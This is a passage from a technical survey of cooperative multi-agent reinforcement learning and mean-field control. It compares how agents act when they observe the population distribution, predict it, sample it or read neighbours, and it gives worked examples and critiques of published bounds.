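$$C^N = \left(1-\tfrac1N\right)C_{\text{deviation}} + \left(1+\tfrac1N\right)C_{\text{average}},$$

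because a finite population's average absorbs part of the independent noise. The two costs depend on separate gains, so changing their weights doesn't move the optimum. The best gains are the same for two agents as for infinitely many.

The finite size can still affect how quickly the gains improve. With N = 2, the deviation cost has half its usual weight, and the deviation gain was slower to learn, while the average gain improved faster at first. Every method had 800 updates of 1,000 trajectories each, with 40 steps per trajectory, and Carmona and Laurière repeated each stochastic run 20 times. The table shows how far the cost of the learned gains was above the optimal infinite-population cost, averaged over the last 200 updates. It includes a second experiment with two numbers per agent, eight gain entries and 24,000 trajectories per update.

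| Simulator | One number per agent | Two numbers per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.217% | 0.0781% |
| 10 agents | not stated | 0.0370% |
| 100 agents | 0.0595% | 0.0324% |
| Infinite population | 0.0623% | 0.0339% |

A simulator with 100 agents was thus as good for training as an exact infinite population, and the tiny differences between them could be due to chance. The columns aren't comparable with each other because the second experiment used far more data and larger perturbations.

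One run of the first experiment takes 32 million time steps to learn two numbers, and one run of the second takes 768 million to learn eight. The estimator needs this much data because it multiplies the whole cost of a trajectory by the perturbation, although only a small part of that cost depends on the perturbation. Near the optimum, a typical trajectory has a cost of about 1, and dividing by the perturbation size of 0.1 gives a contribution of about +10 or −10. Averaging 1,000 of these contributions leaves a standard error of roughly 0.3, while the true slope for the deviation gain at the start of training is only −0.16 (both figures are the author's estimates). A single update is therefore an unreliable guide to the right direction, and the method relies on hundreds of small steps to average out the noise.

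Recent work on single-controller problems suggests that much less data could be enough. According to *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025), early analyses needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε. Li and Xie (2026) reduce this to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*. Cutting the error by a factor of ten requires 10,000 times as much data under the older bound and about ten times as much under the newer one. Their method also needs only a few interactions with the system per update. The 2025 paper instead uses regression to estimate just the matrices that an update requires, and it reuses one dataset for all updates.

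Both results are for a single controller. The split turns a team into single-controller problems, so both should also apply to teams if the learner can measure the cost of the deviations and the cost of the average separately. It can do so if it observes the states and actions and knows the cost weights.

### Finite teams that don't observe the average

In *Decentralized Strategies for Finite Population LQG Social Control*, Guo, Wang and Wang (2026) learn gains for agents that see only their own states. The N agents are identical, and their dynamics don't affect one another. The objective penalizes each agent's distance from Γ times the population average, as well as its action. The noise is multiplicative, so it grows with the agent's state and action. Since no agent observes the average, each uses its own expected state instead, which it can calculate in advance. Each agent's control rule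 has one gain for the difference between its state and that expected state, and another for the expected state.

This substitution brings the number of agents into the Riccati equations. When an agent drifts away from its expected state, it pulls the population average along by 1/N of the drift, which changes its distance from the average. The drifts of different agents are independent, so no other effect remains after taking expectations. In the equation for the deviation gain, the weight Q therefore becomes

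$$Q + \frac1N\left(\Gamma^\top Q\,\Gamma - Q\,\Gamma - \Gamma^\top Q\right).$$

If Γ = 1, this equals Q(1 − 1/N). With two agents, the average moves by half of any one agent's drift, so that agent has less reason to correct it. The equation for the gain on the expected state contains the rest of the bracket, with the factor (N − 1)/N.

The table gives results for the scalar case with A, B, Q, R and Γ all equal to 1 and no multiplicative noise. Over a long horizon, the Riccati equation becomes P² = q(P + 1) with q = 1 − 1/N, and the gain has size P/(P + 1). The table also gives the long-run cost per agent when independent noise of variance 1 is added to each state. All values are the author's own calculations.

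| Agents | Best gain size | Cost with the best gain | Cost with the infinite-population gain, 0.618 | Cost if agents observe the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.033 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 1.500 | 1.501 | 1.456 |
| 100 | 0.616 | 1.606 | 1.606 | 1.602 |

Guo and colleagues motivate their method by saying that infinite-population strategies can lose considerable performance in finite teams. In this example the loss is 3.3% for two agents and less than 0.1% for ten. Not seeing the average costs more, but that loss also shrinks quickly. Agents that do observe it use the gain 0.618 for every team size, because they correct their deviation from the actual average and not from an expected one. (Agents that can't observe the average may also face an extra stability condition if their dynamics are coupled.)

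The learning method is *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating the current gain and improving it. The agents first act with an initial gain plus deliberate noise, so that the data cover a range of states and actions. For each candidate gain, a least-squares regression on these data estimates the cost matrix P and the other quantities needed to compute the next gain. The same data can be reused for every candidate. Guo and colleagues prove that the matrices P decrease at each round and converge to the solution of the Riccati equation, even for some cost weights that are negative in certain directions.

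This involves far fewer unknowns than the number of trajectories gradient descent uses. For example, an agent with two state components and one action has six unknowns. But the learner must know the cost weights, and the regression uses expected values, which in practice are estimated by averaging over many runs. With an infinite horizon, the initial gain must keep the system stable. Guo and colleagues suggest finding such a gain by estimating the dynamics first, so that step isn't model-free.

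Guo and colleagues' first experiment has 100 agents with three state components, a horizon of 6 and Γ = 0.9. Their second has 10 agents with two components, an infinite horizon and Γ = 0.94. The agents' states settle in both, which they take as evidence that the algorithm works. But with the published matrices, the states would decay to zero without any control (the author's calculation), so the settling is only weak evidence that the learned gains are good.

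The second experiment also compares the learned matrices with the exact solutions. The errors are 0.112 for the deviation equation and 0.064 for the other, about 10% and 6% of the size of the matrices. Guo and colleagues don't report how much these errors add to the team's cost.

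## Acting with no sharing at all

An agent that sees only its own state can't observe the population distribution. But if the population is very large and there is no common noise, the agent can calculate the distribution in advance and use it in a rule designed for the observed distribution.

### Replacing the distribution with a prediction

Suppose that training has produced a common rule π(u | x, μ), which gives the probability of action u for an agent in state x when the distribution is μ. All agents learn the initial distribution before the start and use it as their first prediction $\hat\mu_0$. Each then calculates

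$$\hat\mu_{t+1}(y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{u} \hat\mu_t(x)\,\pi(u\mid x,\hat\mu_t)\,P(y\mid x,u,\hat\mu_t)$$

and draws its action at time t from the rule for its own state and $\hat\mu_t$. The true distribution never enters. Since all agents do the same calculation, they arrive at the same prediction without exchanging messages.

In the electricity example, if the controllers calculate that two thirds of the devices will be off at the next step, they all apply the local rule for two thirds, whatever the other devices are actually doing. The predicted path is the same in every run from the same start, so the agents can instead store a timetable with one local rule per time step. They then need synchronised clocks but no further calculation.

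### Training the rule and running it

*On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) combines this device with a learning algorithm. Training uses a simulator with one typical agent and the exact distribution of an infinite population. The team maximises rewards discounted by a factor γ.

1. Start with a rule that has adjustable weights Φ, such as a neural network.
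2. Run the simulator under the current rule and sample a state, a distribution and an action. Estimate the action's *advantage*, meaning how much more total reward it brings than the rule's average action in the same situation.
3. Use many such samples to fit a direction w for changing the weights. A small move along w changes the log-probability of each action, and the fit makes these changes as nearly proportional to the advantages as possible.
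4. Move Φ a small step along w and return to step 2.

This method is called natural policy gradient. After training, each agent receives the weights and the initial distribution. On its own, it then repeatedly draws an action using its own state and the predicted distribution, calculates the next prediction, and observes its next state.

The agents need the transition probabilities for the prediction, but not the rewards. A team that has learned only a rule therefore can't yet run it without sharing. It must also learn the transition probabilities, or record the distribution at each time step in the simulator and store those values.

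With |X| states and |U| actions per agent, the loss in a team of N agents is at most of order max{ε, e}, where

$$e = \frac{\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N}$$

and ε is the learning error. Reaching a learning error of ε takes a number of samples of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, so halving it costs eight times as many. Training far beyond ε = e is pointless. If ε shrinks in step with e, going from 100 agents to 10,000 calls for a learning error ten times smaller and a thousand times as many samples. The bound also contains a term for what the network can't represent, which neither more samples nor more agents will remove.

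If rewards and transitions don't depend on how many agents take each action, the term with |U| disappears from e. For 10,000 agents with 2 states and 100 actions, this cuts e from 0.114 to 0.014.

Mondal and colleagues' theorem compares the team with the best common rule under distribution sharing, considering only rules that respond smoothly to the distribution. They describe this benchmark as the optimum over all policies, including those that use everyone's state. But they assume that all agents can follow the same rule without loss of generality, and the two-agent splitting example contradicts this.

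### Why the loss shrinks like 1/√N

Let $\pi_N$ be the best common rule for N agents, π* the best for an infinite population, and $\hat\pi$ the version of π* that uses predictions. Write $V_N$ and $V_\infty$ for a rule's total reward in the two populations. The proof is a chain of three comparisons:

$$V_N(\pi_N) \le V_\infty(\pi_N) + O(e) \le V_\infty(\pi^*) + O(e) \le V_N(\hat\pi) + O(e).$$

The middle step holds because π* is the best rule for the infinite population. The last step holds because predictions are always right in an infinite population, which makes $\hat\pi$ and π* act identically there.

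We still have to show that a rule yields nearly the same reward in both populations. Given the current states, the agents act and move independently. So if each agent moves to a particular state with probability p, the fraction that lands there has a standard deviation of at most about √(p/N). Summing over all states gives at most √(|X|/N), and the same sum over actions gives at most √(|U|/N). Each step adds a new deviation of this size and carries forward the earlier ones, which may grow.

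The splitting task shows the rate directly. If N agents share nothing and each tosses a fair coin at every step, the expected cost per step for even N is

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{N}{N/2}2^{-N} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt N}.$$

The table also gives the total loss compared with fixed roles, for a discount factor of 0.9. Fixed roles incur no loss after the start. All values are the author's own calculations.

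| Agents | Expected cost per step | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.0398 | 0.358 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 0.036 |

Seeing the distribution would still help a team of 100. The first tosses typically leave about 4 agents too many on one side. If the agents on that side can see this, each can switch with a small probability, chosen so that 4 switch on average, which reduces the typical error to about 1.5 agents. If the agents share nothing, the typical error stays at about 4 agents at every step.

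The theorem's constants are far too loose for a designer to use them to work out how many agents are enough. Even in the formula's most favourable case, where the team considers only rules that ignore the distribution, the bound on the loss for 10,000 agents is 7.7 (the author's calculation). The true loss is 0.036, and the worst possible behaviour would lose only 4.5.

Mondal and colleagues also ran an experiment with firms that can pay to improve their product's quality, which gets harder as the average quality in the market rises. They ran the same learned rule with observed and with predicted distributions, using 25 random seeds. The difference in total reward between the two shrank with more firms and grew with more quality levels.

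This measures what the team loses by predicting, but not how far the rule already was from the optimum. The market is also easy to predict, because quality never falls and, on a scale of 0 to 9, a firm at level 8 or above can't improve. The population therefore stops changing, and new errors stop arising.

### Why the discount factor must be small enough

An error in the predicted distribution can grow from step to step. Mondal and colleagues bound the growth factor by

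$$S = 1 + 2L_P + L_Q(1+L_P),$$

where $L_P$ limits how strongly transitions respond to the distributions of states and actions, and $L_Q$ how strongly the rule responds to the distribution of states. Since a reward t steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, the discounted sum of the errors stays bounded if γS < 1. The theorem requires this.

Suppose that shifting 10% of the population to another state changes an agent's transition probabilities by at most 2 percentage points and its action probabilities by at most 1 percentage point. Then $L_P$ = 0.2 and $L_Q$ = 0.1, so S = 1.52 and the discount factor γ must be below 0.66. For γ = 0.9, S must be below 1.11, which allows only very weak interaction.

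Bayraktar and Kara give an example in which an error grows this way. Each agent moves to state 0 with probability μ(0)², whatever its own state or action, and the cost is μ(0). If everyone starts in state 0, everyone stays there. If only 99% start there, the share falls to 98%, 96% and 92% over the first three steps. After eight steps it is below 8%, while a prediction that started from 100% would still be 100%.

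With a discount factor of 0.9, this 1% mistake about the start gives a predicted total cost of 10, when the true cost is 4.76. With a factor of 0.4, the prediction is 1.67 and the true cost is 1.63 (the author's calculations). The error still grows, but discounting gives it little weight by the time it is large.

Bayraktar and Kara use a less restrictive condition, βK < 1, where β is the discount factor and K is the sum of two numbers. The first measures how strongly transitions respond to the distribution. The second, which is at most 1, measures how much an agent's next state can depend on its current one. If every agent lands in some particular state with probability at least 0.2, whatever it does, the second number is at most 0.8. K can then be below 1, in which case the condition holds for every discount factor. The factor S is never below 1, so the earlier condition fails for some discount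 factors unless the agents and the rule do not depend on the distribution.

### Predicting an average in linear teams

Arabneydi and colleagues prove that prediction also works in both of their settings when the model is known. In the setting with finitely many states, they assume that the agents' initial states are drawn independently from a known distribution and that costs and transitions vary smoothly with the distribution of states and actions. The loss compared with sharing the distribution then goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

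In the linear-quadratic model, agents need only the weighted average $\bar x$. Without sharing, they replace it by a predicted average m. If θ is the optimal gain for deviations and $\bar\theta$ the optimal gain for the average, agent i with weight $\alpha^i$ takes the action

$$u^i_t = \theta x^i_t + \alpha^i(\bar\theta-\theta)\,m_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = \left(A+\bar A+(B+\bar B)\bar\theta\right)m_t.$$

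The true average drifts away from m because of noise. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\bar x_{t+1}-m_{t+1} = \left(A+\bar A+(B+\bar B)\theta\right)(\bar x_t-m_t)+\bar w_t,$$

where $\bar w_t$ is the average noise. The gain in this equation is θ, not $\bar\theta$. Agents can't see the prediction error, so only their responses to their own states can correct it. The matrix in brackets must therefore shrink errors over time, which means that its eigenvalues must have absolute values below 1. (The paper calls the matrix "Hurwitz", a term that normally belongs to continuous time.) The condition holds automatically if the agents' dynamics are separate.

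Take A = B = Q = R = 1, no discounting and no coupling through the actions. The deviation gain is then −0.618. If $\bar A$ = 0.5, the factor is 1.5 − 0.618 = 0.88 and prediction errors die out. If $\bar A$ = 0.7, the factor is 1.08 and they grow. With noise of variance 1 for each agent, 10,000 agents produce an error of about 0.01 in the first step, which grows to 1 in about 58 steps. A million agents only delay this to about 88 steps. (The example is the author's own.)

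A different strategy would avoid this failure without any sharing. A gain of −1 on each agent's own state would stabilise both the deviations and the average, though the penalty on the actions would be higher.

Arabneydi and colleagues suggest learning versions for both models. For finitely many states, Q-learning runs on a grid of predicted distributions. As the team grows and the grid becomes finer, its performance approaches that of the best deterministic rule under distribution sharing. For linear teams, their policy gradient method can use the predicted average in the same way.

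### When the prediction is wrong

The loss from a fixed error in the agents' initial belief doesn't shrink as the team grows. Suppose agents can stay or move, moves always succeed, and the goal is again an even split between two states. The agents believe that 80% of them start in state 0, so under the rule each agent there moves with probability 3/8. If only 60% really start there, 37.5% of the team is in state 0 after the step. The agents now predict an even split and stay where they are. They incur a penalty of 0.125 at every later step, which totals 1.125 with a discount factor of 0.9, regardless of team size (the author's own example).

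In some systems, such errors shrink over time. If all devices in the electricity example run freely, their next states depend only weakly on their current ones, so an error of 0.2 in the predicted share falls to 0.025 after one step and 0.003 after two.

An inaccurate model adds a new error at every step. Bayraktar and Kara let λ be the largest error in the learned costs and transition probabilities. In an infinite population, the predicted distribution is then off by at most

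$$\lambda\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{t-1})$$

after t steps. With λ = 0.01, the bound stays below 0.02 if K = 0.5, but grows by 0.01 per step if K = 1.

How the team collects its data affects λ. In the method of Bayraktar and Kara, agents record their own transitions and costs together with the observed distribution, then fit a linear model by least squares. Training therefore uses distribution sharing even if the team later runs without it. An infinite population that explores with independent randomness can settle at one distribution and learn little about the others, so the agents draw their exploratory rules from a common random source. In a finite team, random fluctuations can provide enough variation without a common source.

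If the true model is within η of some linear model with d features, the learned model is within

$$\eta\left(1+\frac{2\sqrt d}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

of the truth, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is small if the training distributions were too much alike. Consider two states and two features, a constant and the share in state 0. If training covers all shares evenly, the factor in brackets is 12. If it covers only shares between 40% and 60%, the factor is 56 (the author's calculation). Agents that explored differently can also end up with different models, so the team must settle on one before it starts predicting.

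Common noise causes a loss that neither more agents nor a better model can remove. Suppose half of all days have a heatwave. Each household's room is warm with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.2 on others, independently of other households. The grid operator wants every household to cut its consumption during a heatwave and none to do so otherwise. The objective is to minimize the share of households that do the wrong thing.

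The best a household can do alone is to cut consumption if its own room is warm, which is wrong 20% of the time. The expected cost is therefore 0.2 for ten households or ten million, and individual rules don't help. The prediction is useless, since it always says that half the rooms are warm, when the true share is near 80% or 20%. If 100 households see the true share, they can be almost certain of the weather, and the cost is practically zero. (This example, too, is the author's own.)

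Broadcasting the weather would work just as well and would take only one bit. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023), in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams in which all agents observe a random global state, such as the weather. This shared state correlates the agents' own states, so the usual law-of-large-numbers argument doesn't apply directly. They show that the error is still of order (√|X| + √|U|)/√N, regardless of how many values the global state can take.

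Their rules use both the global state and the observed distribution. But once the global state is known, the distribution of an infinite population again follows a fixed path, so agents that receive only the global state should be able to predict the distribution.

### Predicted and observed distributions compared

Bayraktar and Kara bound the loss for agents that use the wrong model in both ways. Let C be the largest cost plus the cost's sensitivity to the distribution, and let $M_N$ be the typical distance between the distribution of N independent draws and the one they come from, which is of order 1/√N. If agents predict the distribution, the loss is at most

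$$2\lambda\,\frac{\beta C-\beta K+1}{(1-\beta)(1-\beta K)} + M_N\,\frac{4\beta C}{(1-\beta)(1-\beta K)}.$$

If they observe it, the second term is the same, but the first is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for β = 0.9.

The difference comes from the proofs, so it doesn't mean that agents should avoid looking at the distribution. With predictions, the sequence of local rules is fixed in advance, and the proof compares its cost under the true and learned models. With observations, the agents use the inaccurate learned model to choose a new rule after each observation, and the proof allows for a possible mistake every time.

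In practice, observation can be much better. Take an infinite population, evenly split between two states, in which agents can stay or move. In reality, 1% of the agents that try to stay in state 0 slip into state 1 at each step, but the learned model says that none do. Agents that predict the distribution see no reason to move, and after 50 steps only 30% of them are left in state 0. Agents that observe the distribution send some back after each step, so the share stays near 49.5%. The discounted total cost is 0.41 with predictions and 0.045 with observations. The bounds are in the opposite order, 2.9 and 29. (All of these figures are the author's calculations.)

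Both bounds measure the loss against the full-sharing optimum with individual rules, not only against the best common rule. Sanjari and colleagues had shown that this gap vanishes but had not determined how fast. For finitely many states and actions, and if βK < 1, the rate is 1/√N. The constants are still loose. For 10,000 agents in the splitting task and a perfect model, the bound is 2.2, while the true loss is 0.036.

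### A hidden state common to all agents

In the household example, the weather is a hidden state that affects everyone, and whether a room is warm or cool is a private, noisy observation of it. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2026) studies such teams over a finite number of time steps. The agents influence the hidden state and the cost only through the distribution of their actions. Each agent remembers all its own observations and actions but never learns anyone else's.

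The hidden state remains random even with infinitely many agents, so nobody can predict the distribution of actions in advance. But given the path of the hidden state so far, the agents' observations are independent of one another. The distribution of actions is then within order 1/√N of its expected value for that path.

In a finite team of N agents, the best common rule for an infinite population therefore does worse than the best policy without sharing by at most an amount of order 1/√N, even when that policy can give agents individual rules. In the household example, the optimum without sharing is 0.2. The loss from common noise remains, but the theorem shows that using a common rule adds little to it.

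The constant in the bound can grow exponentially with the number of time steps, which is also the length of the agents' memory. A small difference in the hidden state changes what the agents observe, which changes their actions and then the next hidden state. The agents also remember every observation, so each one keeps affecting later actions. With a sensitivity of 0.5 for the hidden state's dynamics and 1 for the observations, the main term doubles at every step. Getting the same bound for ten steps as for five then takes roughly a thousand times as many agents.

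The printed formula also sets the error at the first step to zero, which can't be right, because coin tosses in the splitting task already cause a loss of about 0.4/√N at that step. Correcting this changes the constants but not the rate. That rate holds when actions are single numbers, and the error shrinks more slowly when actions have three or more components.

The best common rule may have to randomise its actions, as in the splitting task. Agents can do this one step at a time instead of drawing a complete plan at random before they start. If half the agents should always choose 0 and the other half always 1, each can toss a coin at the first step and then repeat its previous action. Bayraktar and Kara show that agents can replace any random choice among plans with step-by-step choices like these, because each agent's past actions contain all the information it needs about the plan it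 would have drawn.

The paper gives a planning result. Its dynamic program works backwards from the last step, but the state is a probability distribution over entire histories, and each step searches over all rules that use such histories. The paper leaves practical methods, such as policy gradients and rules with a short memory, to future work.

### Training centrally and acting on partial observations

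*Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (Cui, Hauck and colleagues, 2024) provides a learning algorithm for agents that observe their own states and surroundings imperfectly. An example is a swarm in which each robot sees only the headings of nearby robots relative to its own. All agents use the same rule, which maps an agent's current observation to action probabilities. The agents have no memory unless the designer makes it part of the state.

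As in the method of Subramanian and colleagues, a neural network acts as the coordinator during training and chooses a common rule for each distribution, and PPO improves the network, except that here each agent applies the rule to its own observation instead of its state. Without common noise, the path of the distribution is predictable, so the agents don't need the coordinator after training. Feeding the predicted distributions into the network gives a local rule for each time step.

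For this to work, the network must choose the local rules deterministically. Suppose all agents should gather at one of two places, A or B, and the trained network picks one at random. A coordinator could draw once and send everyone to the same place, but agents that draw separately would split up. The local rules themselves may still need to randomise, for instance when the agents should spread out. Cui and colleagues prove that, for finitely many actions and under smoothness conditions, a deterministic choice of local rules is enough for optimality with infinitely many agents. PPO explores by choosing rules at random, so the team has to remove this randomness after training, for example by using the network's average choice.

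The resulting policy becomes optimal among smooth, memoryless common rules as the team grows. For finite sets of states and actions, the approximation error behind this result is of order 1/√N. Smoothness matters because, if the reward jumps when exactly half the agents are in one place, an infinite population can be exactly at the jump while a finite one falls randomly on either side, so the two problems can differ for any N. Another theorem shows that the gradient measured in a finite training team approaches the gradient for the infinite population as the number of agents grows. This justifies training on a finite team, but doesn't guarantee that PPO finds the global optimum.

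The experiments use 200 agents and three random seeds per task. In one task, agents gather in one place using noisy readings of their own position. In the Kuramoto model, oscillators synchronise with their neighbours. In the Vicsek model, moving agents align their headings on surfaces that include a torus and a Möbius strip. The comparison methods are IPPO, which trains agents with PPO without a coordinator, and MAPPO, which adds a central value estimate during training. The new method usually scored about as well as both, so its advantage is its guarantees.

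The usual measure of alignment ranges from 0, when the headings cancel out, to 1, when they all agree. The learned policies exceeded 0.9 on every surface and came close to 0.99 on the torus, where little room for improvement remained. In a reversed task, where agents should avoid alignment, the measure fell to the order of 0.01. This is a weaker result, since 200 random headings would already give about 0.06 on average (the author's calculation).

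Cui and colleagues also ran the trained Vicsek policy on the torus with a fixed sequence of local rules instead of the observed distribution. The agents behaved almost the same as before, even from random starting positions. Knowing the initial distribution exactly may therefore matter little in this task, because each agent can use its neighbours' relative headings to correct its course. Neither the theory nor the experiments include common noise, such as a gust of wind that turns every agent at once, so they don't show how the swarm would respond to it.

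## Sharing with a sample, with neighbours or within groups

Common noise is the strongest reason for agents to keep communicating after training, but they don't need the whole distribution to reduce its effect. In the household example, a household that sees only its own room is wrong 20% of the time. If it also reads two other rooms and follows the majority of the three, its error rate falls to about 10%. With ten other rooms, it falls to 1.2% (own calculations).

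Without common noise, communication is useful mainly when the team is small or when its model or starting point is uncertain. Agents can share something less than the whole distribution by reading only a random sample of the team, their neighbours, or the distributions of some groups.

### Reading a random sample

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) proposes an algorithm, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, for a team with one global agent and n identical local agents. A local agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The global agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. Local agents therefore affect one another only through the global agent's actions.

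Suppose a van serves workers at two sites. At each step, a worker gets a reward of 1 if the van is at the same site and loses 0.1 for changing sites. Moving the van carries no penalty. The team's reward is the average over workers. The best site for the van depends on where the workers are, and the best site for a worker depends on where the van will go.

Training uses a simulator and only k of the n local agents:

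1. Ignore the other local agents, and average the local rewards over the k that remain.
2. Set up a Q-table for the global agent and these k agents, with every entry at zero.
3. For each entry, draw m samples of the next states. Replace the entry with the current reward plus the discounted average of the best entries at those next states.
4. Repeat step 3 until the table has almost stopped changing.

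Because the local agents are interchangeable, the table can store how many of them are in each state and take each action. With two states and two actions per local agent, a table for 10 agents needs 880 entries for each combination of the global agent's state and action. A table for 1,000 agents would need about 670 million (the author's count).

When the full team runs, the global agent draws k local agents at random, looks up the best joint action for their states and carries out its own part. Each local agent separately draws k − 1 others, adds itself to the sample and does the same. Every agent draws a new sample at every step.

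The sample size matters far more than the population size, as in an opinion poll. If half of all agents are in some state, the share in a sample of 100 typically misses by 4.7 percentage points in a population of 1,000 and by 5.0 points in a population of a million. Anand and colleagues bound the error in the Q-values by a constant times the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's, and then convert it into lost reward. Their theorem states that, with high probability, the loss compared with the full-sharing optimum is at most

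$$\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,L}+\frac{4}{\sqrt k},$$

where R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor and L grows only logarithmically with k. Ignoring L, this is of order 1/√k for every n, although the constants make the bound uninformative for moderate k. The last term comes from training on a finite number of samples, so it remains even if k = n.

### When different samples lead to different plans

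The van example shows that the theorem can't hold for every problem that fits the model (the argument and figures are the author's own). Suppose the workers are evenly split and k is odd. For any sample, the best plan is to gather everyone, including the van, at the site where most of the sampled workers are. But different workers draw different samples, so on average half of them go to each site and half miss the van.

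With full sharing, the team would agree on one site and gather there in a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sampled policy loses at least 0.40 relative to full sharing for every odd k below n, so the loss doesn't shrink like 1/√k.

The problem disappears if the van draws one sample and everyone follows the plan for it. The sample may then point to the site with slightly fewer workers, but the expected loss from the extra moves does shrink like 1/√k. Separate samples are harmless in the household example because no household needs to match another's choice. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) presents a later sampling method that aims only for an approximate equilibrium.

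### The cost of sampling and the experiments

In the theorem, the number m of samples per update grows like $k^{3.5+z}$, where z is the number of state-action pairs of one local agent, and the table grows like $k^z$. For z = 4, halving the bound takes four times as many sampled agents and, by these formulas, about 8 million times as many simulator samples. Anand and colleagues suggest setting k to about log n, which limits the computation even for huge teams. But the bound then shrinks so slowly that a team of 1,000 agents would have to grow to a trillion to halve it.

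In the first experiment, eight local agents explored a 6 × 6 grid around a global agent. The reward rose with k, but values of k below 8 gave only marginally less than k = 8. The benchmark was the same algorithm with k = n. In the second experiment, a traffic task, training time rose steeply with k when there were 8 agents, and the reward rose with k when there were 50. The global agent's state in this task was the rounded average of the local states, which the theorem's model doesn't allow. The result therefore suggests that sampling can work outside that model, but it doesn't test the theorem.

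*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to agents with different connections. Each agent samples κ neighbours with probabilities that depend on connection strength. The main term of the bound is of order 1/√κ.

### Why distant agents matter less

In many networks, an agent directly affects only its neighbours, as when a traffic jam spills into the next street. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks in which each agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of its neighbours. Each agent has its own reward, and the team maximises the discounted average of these rewards.

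If every agent acts only on its own state, influence travels at most one link per step. An agent κ + 1 links away can't affect agent i's reward until step κ + 1, when that reward has weight $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. Let $Q_i$ be the part of the team's Q-function that comes from agent i's rewards. Changing the states and actions of all agents more than κ links away then changes $Q_i$ by at most

$$c\rho^{\kappa+1}, \qquad c=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma},\quad \rho=\gamma,$$

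where $\bar r$ is the largest reward. Qu and colleagues call this the *exponential decay property*.

With γ = 0.9, reducing this error to 1% of its largest possible value requires κ = 43, which is too many links for most uses. The error decays faster if the influence of the agents' initial states fades quickly. If the distance between the distribution of each agent's state and action and its long-run form halves at every step, ρ falls to 0.45 and κ = 4 is enough (the author's calculation, with the constant in the mixing condition set to 1).

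The number of agents within κ links also affects the size of the table. On a line, four links in each direction cover 9 agents, so a table for two states and two actions per agent has 4⁹ = 262,144 entries. On a square grid, the same radius covers 41 agents, and the table would have about 5 × 10²⁴ entries.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) notes that, without discounting, the decay can't hold for every problem, because the general problem is intractable. It does hold for a large class of problems, including those where neighbours influence one another weakly enough.

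### Learning from the neighbourhood

Qu and colleagues use the decay to train policies that let each agent act on its own state alone, without communicating after training. During training, each agent records the states and actions within κ links and learns a small Q-table for its own reward. It then adds up the estimates of all agents within κ links and updates its policy along the resulting gradient. With κ = 0, the agents learn independently.

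The theorem guarantees an approximate *stationary point*, a policy at which the gradient is almost zero. The average squared gradient falls to order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$, but a small gradient doesn't imply a small optimality gap.

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, two agents each choose a or b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If both start out choosing a with probability less than 1/3, each gains by choosing a less often, so gradient ascent leads them both to b and a reward of 1.

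In the second example, an agent pushes a hidden object left or right among three positions and earns 1 whenever the object isn't in the middle. The agent can't see the object, so its policy is just a probability of pushing left. At probability 1/2, the effects of pushing left and right cancel and the gradient is zero. The average reward there is 2/3, the lowest of any policy, while a probability of 1/4 gives 10/13, so this policy isn't even person-by-person optimal. Random noise in training would push the agent away from it, but a guarantee that the gradient is small doesn't rule it out.

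For their own algorithm, which estimates Q-values from a limited number of features, Zhang and colleagues reduce the neighbourhood's contribution to the squared gradient to order $\rho^{2(\kappa+1)}$. They also test whether larger neighbourhoods help, using machines whose condition depends on that of adjacent machines. With the machines in a line and 16 features, agents trained on direct neighbours earned 0.676 per step, compared with 0.392 for agents trained on a radius of three links. With 32 features, which can represent more of the extra information, the two did equally well.

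### Reading neighbours while the team runs

Agents can also use their neighbours' states when they act. This may improve their decisions, but it weakens the argument for decay, because a policy that reads agents κ links away can carry influence κ links in one step. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find conditions under which such policies are nearly optimal anyway. The best policy that reads κ links falls short of the full-sharing optimum by at most

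$$\frac{\bar r(4-3\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(4-5\gamma)}\cdot\frac{1}{(\kappa+1)^{\mu}},$$

where the exponent μ is larger if agents influence one another less. They also give an algorithm that comes within the same order of the optimum. It alternates between estimating Q-values from nearby agents and improving the policies with those estimates.

The conditions are severe. The discount factor must be below 0.8, the influences on each agent's transitions must add up to less than 1/2, and the objective must include a large bonus for entropy, which measures how random the actions are. With two actions and γ = 0.5, the weight on entropy must be at least 109 times the largest reward. For ten agents, the optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability between 49.96% and 50.04% in every state. Choosing actions by tossing a fair coin, regardless of anyone's state, would lose less than 0.2% of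 the largest possible total reward. The author calculated these figures from the paper's formulas.

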